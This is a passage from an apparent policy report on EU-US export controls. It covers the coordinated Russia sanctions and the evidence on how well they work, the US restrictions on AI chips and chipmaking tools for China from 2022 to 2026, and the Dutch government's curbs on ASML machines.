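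The exclusions list is the best evidence against the claim that the TTC was necessary for the alignment. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were on the list from the first day, alongside the EU. None of them belonged to the TTC, so ordinary diplomacy was enough to bring them in. The TTC may still have saved time with the EU, which had 27 governments to satisfy, but the two sides also used other channels. Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, met Seibert when he went to Brussels in June 2022 to discuss enforcement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout of Deputy Secretary Don Graves meeting with European Commission* (2022).

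The sanctions of 2014 also explain part of the speed. The Council could widen its existing ban and its list of named companies. BIS already had a list of military end users and had written the 52 control entries long before, so neither side had to invent many technical definitions in February 2022. Some of the people were the same too. KVIA, a Texas news outlet, reported that Singh and Adeyemo had both worked in the Obama administration, which imposed the American sanctions of 2014.

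However, the old regulations do not explain why the governments were willing to use them. In 2014 the Council had the same power to impose sanctions as in 2022, and the same need for unanimity, but it did not adopt its main trade restrictions until 31 July, more than four months after Russia annexed Crimea.

Preparation among the G7, a group of seven large economies, may also have helped. All seven members either wrote the new rules or were on the first exclusions list. CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025) recounts that Biden threatened the most severe sanctions ever imposed before the invasion, and that many European leaders echoed him. But they could share that threat without agreeing on which exports to control. Singh took Biden's words to mean freezing the reserves of Russia's central bank, a measure unrelated to controls on goods such as chips or diesel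 engines. The public evidence suggests that the detailed work on export controls took place during the American visits to European capitals and in the talks between Singh and Seibert, rather than in the G7.

The remaining explanation is the war itself. An invasion on this scale made it very hard for any EU government to defend a veto, and Kendler allowed that "common purpose" had perhaps enabled the allies to achieve more than they otherwise would have. Officials had prepared the texts in advance, so the shock of the invasion cannot explain them, but the prospect of war may have helped officials prepare. *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak 2022), an Associated Press account of how the two sides crafted the sanctions, takes its headline from a quotation that ends with the warning "you're not going to want to be a holdout". One would use that argument on a hesitant government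 before a war, when it can still imagine staying out.

American officials also avoided asking for everything at once. According to KVIA, they left a measure targeting a payment system out of the first round, partly to placate European allies, many of which relied on that system to buy Russian fuel. Export controls were an easier request because, although some European manufacturers would lose their Russian customers, the controls did not threaten the supply of fuel for heating.

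## Has the alignment on Russia lasted, and has it worked?

The 2022 controls are still in force in both the EU and the US, but the EU has made most of the visible extensions since January 2025. Direct sales to Russia of the parts it most needs for weapons have almost stopped. Russia still gets many of them through China, Hong Kong and other intermediaries, and it appears to pay more for at least some.

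### From writing rules to tracing shipments

A ban on sales to Russia does not by itself stop an Austrian distributor from selling microcontrollers to a trader in Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Russia. If the trader then sends the chips on to Russia, the distributor may never find out. Once the rules were in place, officials therefore needed the names of such traders more than new entries on the control lists.

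When Graves met Seibert in Brussels in June 2022, the two sides agreed to regularly exchange enforcement information, share more about diversion networks and support investigations, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. A TTC statement from May 2023, reprinted by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, says that through this cooperation the two sides identified the goods that mattered most on the battlefield and designed restrictions on technology found in Iranian-made drones. The two sides were also coordinating their approaches to transit countries and training officials there to spot evasion.

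Much of the work took place outside the TTC. Bromley and Brockmann describe the GECC as the main vehicle for coordinating the Russia controls. All 27 EU member states belong to it, but the EU itself does not. The G7 set up its own enforcement group, in which the EU takes part. Since 2023 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have also exchanged detailed information through the Export Enforcement Five, which has no European member apart from the UK.

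### The common high priority list

The most concrete joint product is a list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes, which the United States drew up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. BIS published 38 entries in July 2023 and later added seven. Five more, for machine tools, brought the total to 50 by February 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) sorts them into tiers:

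| Tier | Customs codes | Main contents | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Guided weapons need them, Russia does not make them and few companies do |
| 2 | 5 | Wireless and navigation equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, cameras | Weapons use them, but more countries supply them |
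| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optics, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other weapon parts |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Production of components |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Precision manufacturing |

The list is a warning to exporters, banks and shipping companies about goods with a high risk of diversion, including some too ordinary for the American control list, but it does not itself ban anything. Each entry is a six-digit customs code instead of the technical description used in export control lists. Customs declarations already carry these codes, so a bank clerk can check a shipment without engineering knowledge.

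The codes are also imprecise. Code 8542.31 covers all processors and controllers, so it does not distinguish a chip for a missile from a chip for a washing machine. The *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) is available on the British government's website in Russian, Turkish, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin, which suggests where the allies thought the goods were going.

### Pressure on the intermediaries

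The EU has mostly tried to reach foreign traders through its own exporters. Since March 2024, Article 12g of its sanctions regulation has required companies that sell high-priority items to most countries outside the coalition to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in the contract, along with a remedy for breach. The clause suits governments that object to American jurisdiction over foreign companies, because it binds the buyer through a contract rather than European law. But the exporter has to discover any breach and act on it.

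Control over re-exports also weakens with each resale. In the Daily Times' *Despite sanctions, Russia still gets hands on Western goods*, an executive at a European maker of precision machinery said the firm's lawyers had advised getting no-re-export promises from every client worldwide. But Lavarde, a compliance adviser, said, "One can imagine controlling the first re-export, but not the tenth."

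The EU and the US can also list a foreign trader by name. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted three sanctions packages (batches of measures that the Council adopts together) in 2024, targeting organisations tied to Russia's military industry both inside and outside the country. Listing a trader makes it harder for it to buy European goods, but a new company can take over its orders.

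The American threat to banks has been harder to avoid. An executive order of December 2023 authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry, and few international banks could do without access to the US financial system. The clearest case is India, where Russia bought roughly $1–10 million of tier 3.A goods a month in 2023, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. Monthly purchases reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, Adeyemo reportedly sent India's banking association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat. Purchases still rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. The threat probably contributed to the fall, though the two governments were also trying to balance their growing trade.

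### How well do the authorities enforce the rules?

BIS officers visit foreign buyers to check that American goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 such visits relating mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers found nothing wrong in 544 cases and signs of a violation in 38, and they could not complete the other 94.

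The auditors doubted that BIS had chosen the right buyers to visit, which makes the clean result in 80% of visits less reassuring. Most of the specialists they interviewed did not know or use the bureau's guidelines for picking targets. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus in this period and had closed only seven, although a case normally takes four to five years. The audit covers nothing after September 2023, so BIS may have improved since.

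In Europe, exporters can look for a lenient customs office. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026), a report on the European Court of Auditors' findings, says that customs officers in the Baltic states ask for more documents than those in Italy and Bulgaria before letting sanctioned goods leave. The EU's special envoy tries to persuade transit countries to stop the trade but cannot offer them money. The Commission passed on only 10% of 2,600 whistleblower reports, mostly to national authorities, which did not have to say what they did with them.

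### What customs records show

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers have to add up what other countries report selling to it. Risinger and colleagues, at the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), did this for goods under the 50 high-priority codes. They found that the total value of these imports fell to well under half its pre-invasion level immediately after the controls began and stayed below half for an extended period. Over that time Russia was expanding its arms industry and presumably wanted more of these goods.

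Direct sales from coalition countries nearly disappeared. China's share rose from about 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, and is higher for some products. In 2025 China accounted for 95% of reported exports to Russia of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. Coalition countries had previously supplied about half.

The effect of the controls varies a lot by product. Russia used to rely on the Netherlands for chips. Dutch shipments were about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million in December, apparently because Russian buyers were stockpiling. Hong Kong later became the largest source but did not replace the Dutch volumes, and some of the chips it ships are probably Western. Russia found other suppliers of bearings, optics and similar parts in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports of these goods may have fallen little. Russia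 now imports more machine tools than before, and most are Chinese, although European and other coalition makers once supplied nearly all of them.

The same institute had earlier reached much more pessimistic conclusions. KSE Institute (2024) put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before sanctions. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (April 2024) found in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* that imports had surged since mid-2022 and were close to their pre-invasion level.

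The gap between a fall of 10% and a fall of more than half is probably partly due to the use of different data. The 2024 studies used Russian customs records of individual shipments, which researchers could still obtain unofficially for 2023. The newer figures depend on reports from exporting countries, some of which now have a reason to hide their sales. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail, and Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of data and found substantial underreporting, with China and Hong Kong as likely sources. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the newer headline figure, but nobody outside Russia can say by how much.

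Shipment records also list the manufacturer. Re: Russia (2024), an analysis site that summarised the KSE study, reports that US producers accounted for 25.5% of the military goods Russia imported in those ten months, and EU producers for 6.1%. Many Western companies make their products in Asia, and independent distributors then resell them, so these products can keep reaching Russia even when direct exports from the coalition fall almost to zero.

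These goods are difficult to trace through transit countries. The European Court of Auditors found that EU sales of selected high-priority goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey rose alongside those countries' sales to Russia and Belarus, which suggests re-export but does not prove it. The KSE researchers found little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, apart from network equipment. Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy so much from the coalition for ordinary purposes that shipments meant for Russia are not noticeable in the trade totals.

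### What Russia pays

If Russia has to pay smugglers and middlemen, its import prices should rise even when the goods get through. In the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) compared the prices per item that Russia and other buyers pay for goods under the same customs code. They capped extreme prices and weighted the results by quantity. A premium of 100% means that Russia pays twice as much as other buyers.

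Russia's premium on Chinese goods reached about 300% in 2025, so it paid roughly four times what China's other customers paid. Its premium on goods from all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

These figures are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Suppose Chinese exporters sell a component to Russia for $20 and to everyone else for $5, while the world average price is $14. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 43% more than the world average. Cheaper purchases from non-Chinese suppliers lower the overall figure further. In tier 2, one of the two largest tiers by value, Russia pays these suppliers less than the world price.

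The controls may not explain all of the Chinese premium. Russia already paid one in 2021, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller quantities, and a customs code can contain both cheap and expensive versions of a product. But the premium doubled in 2023, when China began selling Russia much more, and it kept rising as Russia's dependence grew, as one would expect when a supplier knows its customer has few alternatives. For example, Russia paid only a modest premium on Chinese machine tools before the war and about 300% in 2025. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim to have established the cause, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how one combines the prices.

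### Parts in recovered weapons

Investigators in Ukraine take apart missiles and drones and record who made the components. Almost all the foreign parts they find come from companies headquartered in coalition countries, according to *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the KSE study. The Commission has reviewed outside data of this kind and found that recently made Russian weapons still contain EU parts.

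Such finds prove that a part reached Russia, and a date stamp can sometimes show that it was made after the ban. Without a date, the part may have come from a stockpile, such as the one Russia seems to have built in December 2021. The finds are a poor guide to quantity because they do not show how many similar parts Russia failed to buy. They also cannot show which missiles Russia built late, built with worse electronics or never built because it lacked components.

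### Costly or blunted?

The case that the controls substantially raised Russia's costs is strongest for goods from China, where the price premium is large and grew along with Russia's dependence. The case is weaker for Russia's purchases as a whole, because the overall premium is moderate and depends on how it is estimated. Even a high price may not matter much to a government at war, since a guidance chip that costs four times as much is still a small part of the price of a missile.

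The case that circumvention weakened the controls has better direct evidence, from the 2023 shipment records and the recovered weapons. But this evidence does not show that the controls failed. Russia needed more components for wartime production than before, so imports 10% below the old level would have left some of that demand unmet. The controls have made components harder and more expensive to obtain, but have not cut off the supply. How much this has reduced Russia's weapons output is unknown.

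It is hard to judge whether the controls have worked because the governments never said how large an effect they wanted. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the agencies were measuring progress against specific targets. According to the Kyiv Post, the GAO concluded that the controls had hindered but not stopped the flow of high-priority goods. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission also lacked clearly defined criteria for judging the economic impact of EU trade sanctions.

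### Since January 2025

The EU had adopted 15 packages of sanctions on Russia by the end of 2024 and 21 by August 2026. The 16th, in February 2025, restricted video-game controllers, which Russian soldiers use to fly drones. Later in 2026, the EU adopted its largest set of listings so far, covering almost 1,600 people and organisations in Russia's military industry and its supply chains, according to *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

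On 25 November the Council tightened export restrictions on 15 more Russian organisations (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). It also delisted one organisation that had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

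EU member states still struggle to agree on new sanctions, though diplomats had hoped these would pass more smoothly after the departure of Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian leader who had often held them up. Member states stripped back the mid-2026 package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap, according to Jozwiak in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*. Those disputes did not concern chips or machine tools, on which the governments seem to agree more readily.

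Washington appears to have made no comparable series of additions to its technology controls. Its most prominent new measures have concerned oil, first tightening restrictions and then easing them. In October 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. In March 2026, after war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, it issued a temporary waiver, and China's big oil companies began seeking Russian cargoes again after a four-month break, according to AmCham Russia (2026).

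The older parts of the two systems still match fairly well. The American regulations in force in August 2026 still included the Russia FDPR and the exclusion for partner countries, and in July Risinger and Hilgenstock still described the high-priority list as common to the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The lists of companies were never identical and have probably diverged further. If only the EU has listed a trader in a third country, that trader can still order from an American distributor, unless the distributor has reason to know that the goods are going to Russia.

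The joint bodies have become much less visible. The TTC's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, appears to have been its last. When the Commission reported on the GECC in June 2026, it described participation from 2024, and there is little public sign that the GECC or the G7 enforcement group has met since January 2025. Officials may still exchange names of suspect traders, which rarely makes the news.

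The controls can outlast the meetings because each side runs its own. US controls remain in force until BIS changes them, while the EU's lapse unless the Council renews them every six or twelve months.

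## What has the United States restricted for China, and where did the EU stand?

On 7 October 2022, less than eight months after the United States and the EU imposed matching controls on Russia, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It did so without the EU. The United States has since changed its policy several times, and by May 2026 it had licensed sales to China of chips about three times as powerful as one it had blocked in 2022.

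### The rule of October 2022

The rule created a new entry on the American control list for the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell under this entry if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

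For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The transfer rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, which have to keep exchanging results.

Exporters now needed a licence to send these chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would usually presume denial. A new FDPR extended the requirement to chips made abroad with specified American technology. Without it, the rule would not have covered many of the chips it was meant to restrict, because Nvidia, the American market leader, relies on factories in Taiwan.

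BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. In another change, it extended American rules to more foreign-made goods bound for any of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI company Megvii.

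BIS listed certain advanced chipmaking machines and required a licence to send them to China. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew the item would help make chips at a Chinese factory that produced advanced chips.

The last part of the rule required "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence to ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction. For example, if a German company builds an etching machine with no American parts, software or tools, neither the de minimis rule nor the FDPR applies to the machine. But if the company sends an American engineer to repair it at an advanced chip factory in Shanghai, that engineer needs a licence from BIS.

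### What officials wanted to prevent

BIS wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips with military uses, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS mentioned the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions, and the surveillance of citizens in the rule.

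BIS's most specific example was the National University of Defense Technology, which had built two supercomputers with American processors. BIS believed that China used them in work on nuclear explosives. But the university had been on the Entity List since 2015, so this example alone does not explain why BIS needed controls on the whole country. BIS justified the country-wide controls by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion". If civilian companies pass technology to the armed forces, an exporter cannot easily tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one. The case for a country-wide rule therefore depends on how often such transfers happen, which BIS did not estimate.

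### One chip under two tests

Nvidia's A100 was among the chips the rule stopped, because it met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* gives its transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second. Its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same as the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 could calculate as fast as the A100, but it met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, so Nvidia could sell it in China without one.

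In October 2023 BIS rewrote the test. It dropped the transfer rate and added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that a data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if it met either of these conditions:

- a score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

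The A800 met the first condition, and Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new rule to capture it. BIS included the density condition because it worried that Chinese companies would get around a limit on the score by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia cut the A800 in half, each half would have half the score and half the area, so the density would stay the same.

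| | A100 | A800 | Half an A800 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 400 at most |
| Performance score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,496 |
| Silicon area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 413 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Licence for China, October 2022 test | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for China, October 2023 test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

BIS treated some weaker data-centre chips and the fastest gaming chips more leniently. Exporters had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping them to China.

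In the update, BIS also extended the chip controls to another 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared they would become channels to China. It also began to require licences for sales of the chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. One of CSET's examples is a sale of Nvidia's H100, a more powerful successor to the A100, to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany. BIS would decide case by case whether to allow the sale, even though both the buyer and the chips would be in the EU.

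BIS left one large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them from a foreign cloud provider. CSET expected the government to deal with this in the following year, but it took three years.

### What the two sides said together

BIS described the 2022 chip control as "unilateral" and promised to replace it with a multilateral control if an export control regime adopted one. Russia's veto at Wassenaar made adoption unlikely.

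The rule had no exclusions list like the one that exempted European exporters from the Russia FDPR. Allied companies that owned chip factories in China did get a smaller concession. BIS would consider applications to supply those factories with equipment case by case instead of presuming denial.

Washington could restrict chip exports to China without the EU, because the leading designers were American and the new foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered production in Taiwan. It needed European help to restrict chipmaking equipment, and it asked the Dutch government for that help.

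The TTC continued to meet, and its statements on Russia became more specific. A European Commission factsheet (2024) lists the Russia controls under the May 2022 meeting as "agreed in record time". In December 2022, the two sides planned to tell each other regularly which licences they had granted and refused, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) cites "a continuous alignment of our regulations" and a new platform for exchanging data on Russia licences.

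The EU and the United States reported no similar coordination on China. They met in December 2022, two months after the US chip rule, but did not mention the rule in the export control section of their joint statement. The semiconductor section covered shortages and subsidies. They did name China in raising concerns about its industrial policy and the difficulties Western medical device companies faced there.

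In 2023 and 2024 the EU and the United States also became concerned about legacy chips, the older, simpler kinds used in cars and household appliances. They feared that state support in other countries would create a glut and leave their own industries dependent on imports. This concern is about Chinese exports, whereas the American controls restrict what China can buy. At the April 2024 meeting Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, spoke about legacy chips, and nobody asked her about controls on advanced ones, according to Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing* (2024).

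Even the milder language was hard to agree on. Washington wanted strong wording about China's trade practices in the May 2023 statement, according to Agence Europe's *EU and United States seek to reassure on state of relations*. Several member states objected to the draft. Marchal reports in *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement* that the Commission persuaded the Americans to delete the words "in particular by China" from the passage on semiconductors. The published text expresses concern about the "non-market" policies affecting legacy chips without saying whose they are. Member states were unlikely to let the Commission endorse a ban on selling advanced chips to China if they would not let it name China in a complaint about legacy ones.

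In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the two sides also promised to "further consult each other in advance" of new controls on sensitive items. Less than five months later, BIS published its revised chip test. American officials may well have told the Commission beforehand, which would have satisfied the promise, but the EU adopted no accompanying measure.

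### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of American AI chips to almost every country. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top tier and could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier, and BIS would refuse to license sales to them. Most countries were in the middle tier. BIS capped the computing power each of them could import, but trusted companies could apply to exceed the cap.

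The rule put ten EU member states in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle tier, although BIS had included all 27 on the Russia exclusions list.

This would have caused practical trouble as well as offence. Under EU law a German distributor can send chips to a data centre in Poland as freely as to one in Munich, but the Diffusion Rule would have treated the shipment to Poland as a re-export to a restricted country. Two members of the Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day of the announcement that they were concerned. They argued that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits was in America's own interest, and that the EU was not a security risk.

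The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

After the rule ended, the United States remained interested in where Europe's chips end up. In a joint statement on trade that August, the EU said it would buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to "avoid technology leakage to destinations of concern", which the South China Morning Post took to mean China. This is the nearest the EU has come to publicly promising to align with the United States on AI chips. But the promise was to protect technology that Europe buys from the United States, and it did not commit the EU to its own control list.

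### Chip sales to China since 2025

After the 2023 update, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which was weak enough to stay within the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The administration then went much further and allowed sales of the H200. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure that BIS introduced in 2022, more than three times the A100's score, though it is not Nvidia's best chip. BIS approved the first licences in December 2025. In January 2026 it published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that met extra security requirements.

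In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released the licensing records. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, report that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties. The chips were Nvidia H200s and a comparable AMD model. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the US Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

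BIS approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that the two chipmakers had asked to sell, which could suggest careful review. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Approvals are also a poor guide to what China received. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia says it made only "limited shipments". In mid-November 2026 it disclosed that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, despite holding licences to do so.

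While it was approving these sales, the administration tightened controls on indirect access. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

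On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on rented computing power. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Depending on the exceptions, that could include data centres in the EU. Four days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that no further chip restrictions were necessary. His claim about remote access was premature, because the rule takes effect in February 2027, 90 days after its announcement, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

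### What the reversals did to the case for alignment

American officials had asked allies to give up sales for the sake of security. In 2022 they argued that chips like the A100 could help China design nuclear weapons. That argument is much harder to make to a European government now that BIS has licensed sales of a chip three times as powerful to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. European toolmakers could fairly ask why they should lose Chinese customers while Nvidia and AMD gain them.

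The American position may be consistent. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine lets a factory produce chips for years. A government could sensibly sell the chips and withhold the machines, especially if it wants Chinese companies to keep depending on American suppliers. But in 2022 BIS set out to limit both what China could buy and what it could make. The newer reasoning also suits Europe less, because the United States has AI chips to sell and Europe mostly has the machines. Both sides lost business under the 2022 policy, but American chipmakers regain some of theirs under the newer one.

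The speed of the US changes also makes them hard for the EU to match. The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. If the EU had tried to match it through ordinary legislation, the Commission would probably still have been drafting the proposal when the United States dropped the ban. A member state could have adopted a national control in time, but it would have had to explain to its companies why they were still under a restriction that the United States had abandoned.

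A European government might align with US controls because it decides that advanced Chinese chips threaten its own security. The H200 licences change little for such a government, but they matter more to governments that were considering controls mainly because Washington had asked.

### What "no joint controls" means

The EU and the United States restrict some of the same exports to China. Both draw on the Wassenaar list, and national lists and the EU's 2025 update to Annex I have increased the overlap. But their China controls lack the features that made their Russia controls joint.

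The EU and the United States have no common control list for China. The EU copied dozens of American entries into Annex VII for Russia, but it has never copied the American chip thresholds of 2022 or 2023.

The EU and the United States also have no common licensing policy. BIS presumes denial for the most advanced chips and for many tools, while each EU member state decides for itself. If a German and an American company both want to sell the same type of listed machine to the same Chinese factory, the German authorities can approve the German company's sale while BIS refuses the American company's.

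The EU and the US have no shared procedure for controls on China. Neither has to consult the other before changing a control or granting a licence, and the TTC's data platform covered only licences for Russia.

Pax Silica, the newest transatlantic arrangement on chips, does not fill these gaps, because joining it does not oblige the EU to refuse any export to China. The United States launched the initiative in late 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals among friendly countries and to reduce dependence on single suppliers. In June 2026 the member states' ambassadors cleared the way for the EU to join, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that some member states still wanted a firmer reference to European unity in the text, because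 they feared that Washington might use the initiative to divide them.

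## How did the Netherlands come to restrict chipmaking machines on its own?

The Dutch government first stopped a sale of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019, when it withheld a licence for an EUV machine that was already on the EU's common control list. In 2023 it created a national list for immersion DUV machines and other tools, and it extended that list in 2024 and 2025. American pressure preceded most of these steps, and no EU institution had to approve any of them.

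### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Netherlands gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the buyer as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content was below the 25% threshold. Washington therefore could not block the sale under the ordinary de minimis rule.

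The Americans turned to persuasion. Defence officials from the two countries met several times, including at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. On a visit to the Netherlands that June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials raised the sale again and gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

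ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. Officials would normally consider a renewal within the following eight weeks, but a public Dutch database showed no new licence in that period, during which the White House meeting took place. The American ambassador later confirmed that the United States wanted to discourage such exports, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Dutch foreign ministry said only that the government had sovereign discretion over licences and that it did not comment on individual cases. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, although the Dutch may also have found the intelligence convincing.

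The government needed no new law because ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export EUV machines, which were on the Wassenaar list and so in Annex I. The Commerce Department's own audit makes it unlikely that American rules from 2019 stopped the sales, although some later accounts, such as Fortune (2024), say they did.

Immersion DUV machines, by contrast, were not in Annex I, so the Dutch had no routine licence to withhold. ASML kept shipping them, and at the start of 2020 it expected its sales to China to grow.

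### The understanding of January 2023

The American controls of October 2022 did not close this gap. Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the new foreign direct product rule applied to chips but not to the machines that make them. American toolmakers complained about having to give up Chinese customers whom ASML or its Japanese counterparts could then supply.

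Emily Benson, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese governments also feared foreign competitors would replace their companies in China, which could eventually cost them their technological lead. Both governments had to work out which technologies to restrict and whether their laws allowed restrictions like the American ones.

Officials from the three countries concluded their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the agreement would extend some of the October controls to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The governments did not announce the agreement, which Swanson's sources attributed to its sensitivity. Without a published text, outsiders could only infer each government's promises from the rules it later adopted.

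ASML said the next day that it understood that "steps have been made towards an agreement between governments" (ASML (2023)). Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company had no representatives at the negotiations, which he called "geopolitical, not geobusiness". He told Fortune (2023) that ASML's role was to make sure people understood how the industry worked.

Japan acted first, adopting controls on chipmaking equipment on 23 May 2023 that took effect in July. The government amended a ministerial ordinance to do this, and did not have to comply with any equivalent of the Dual-Use Regulation.

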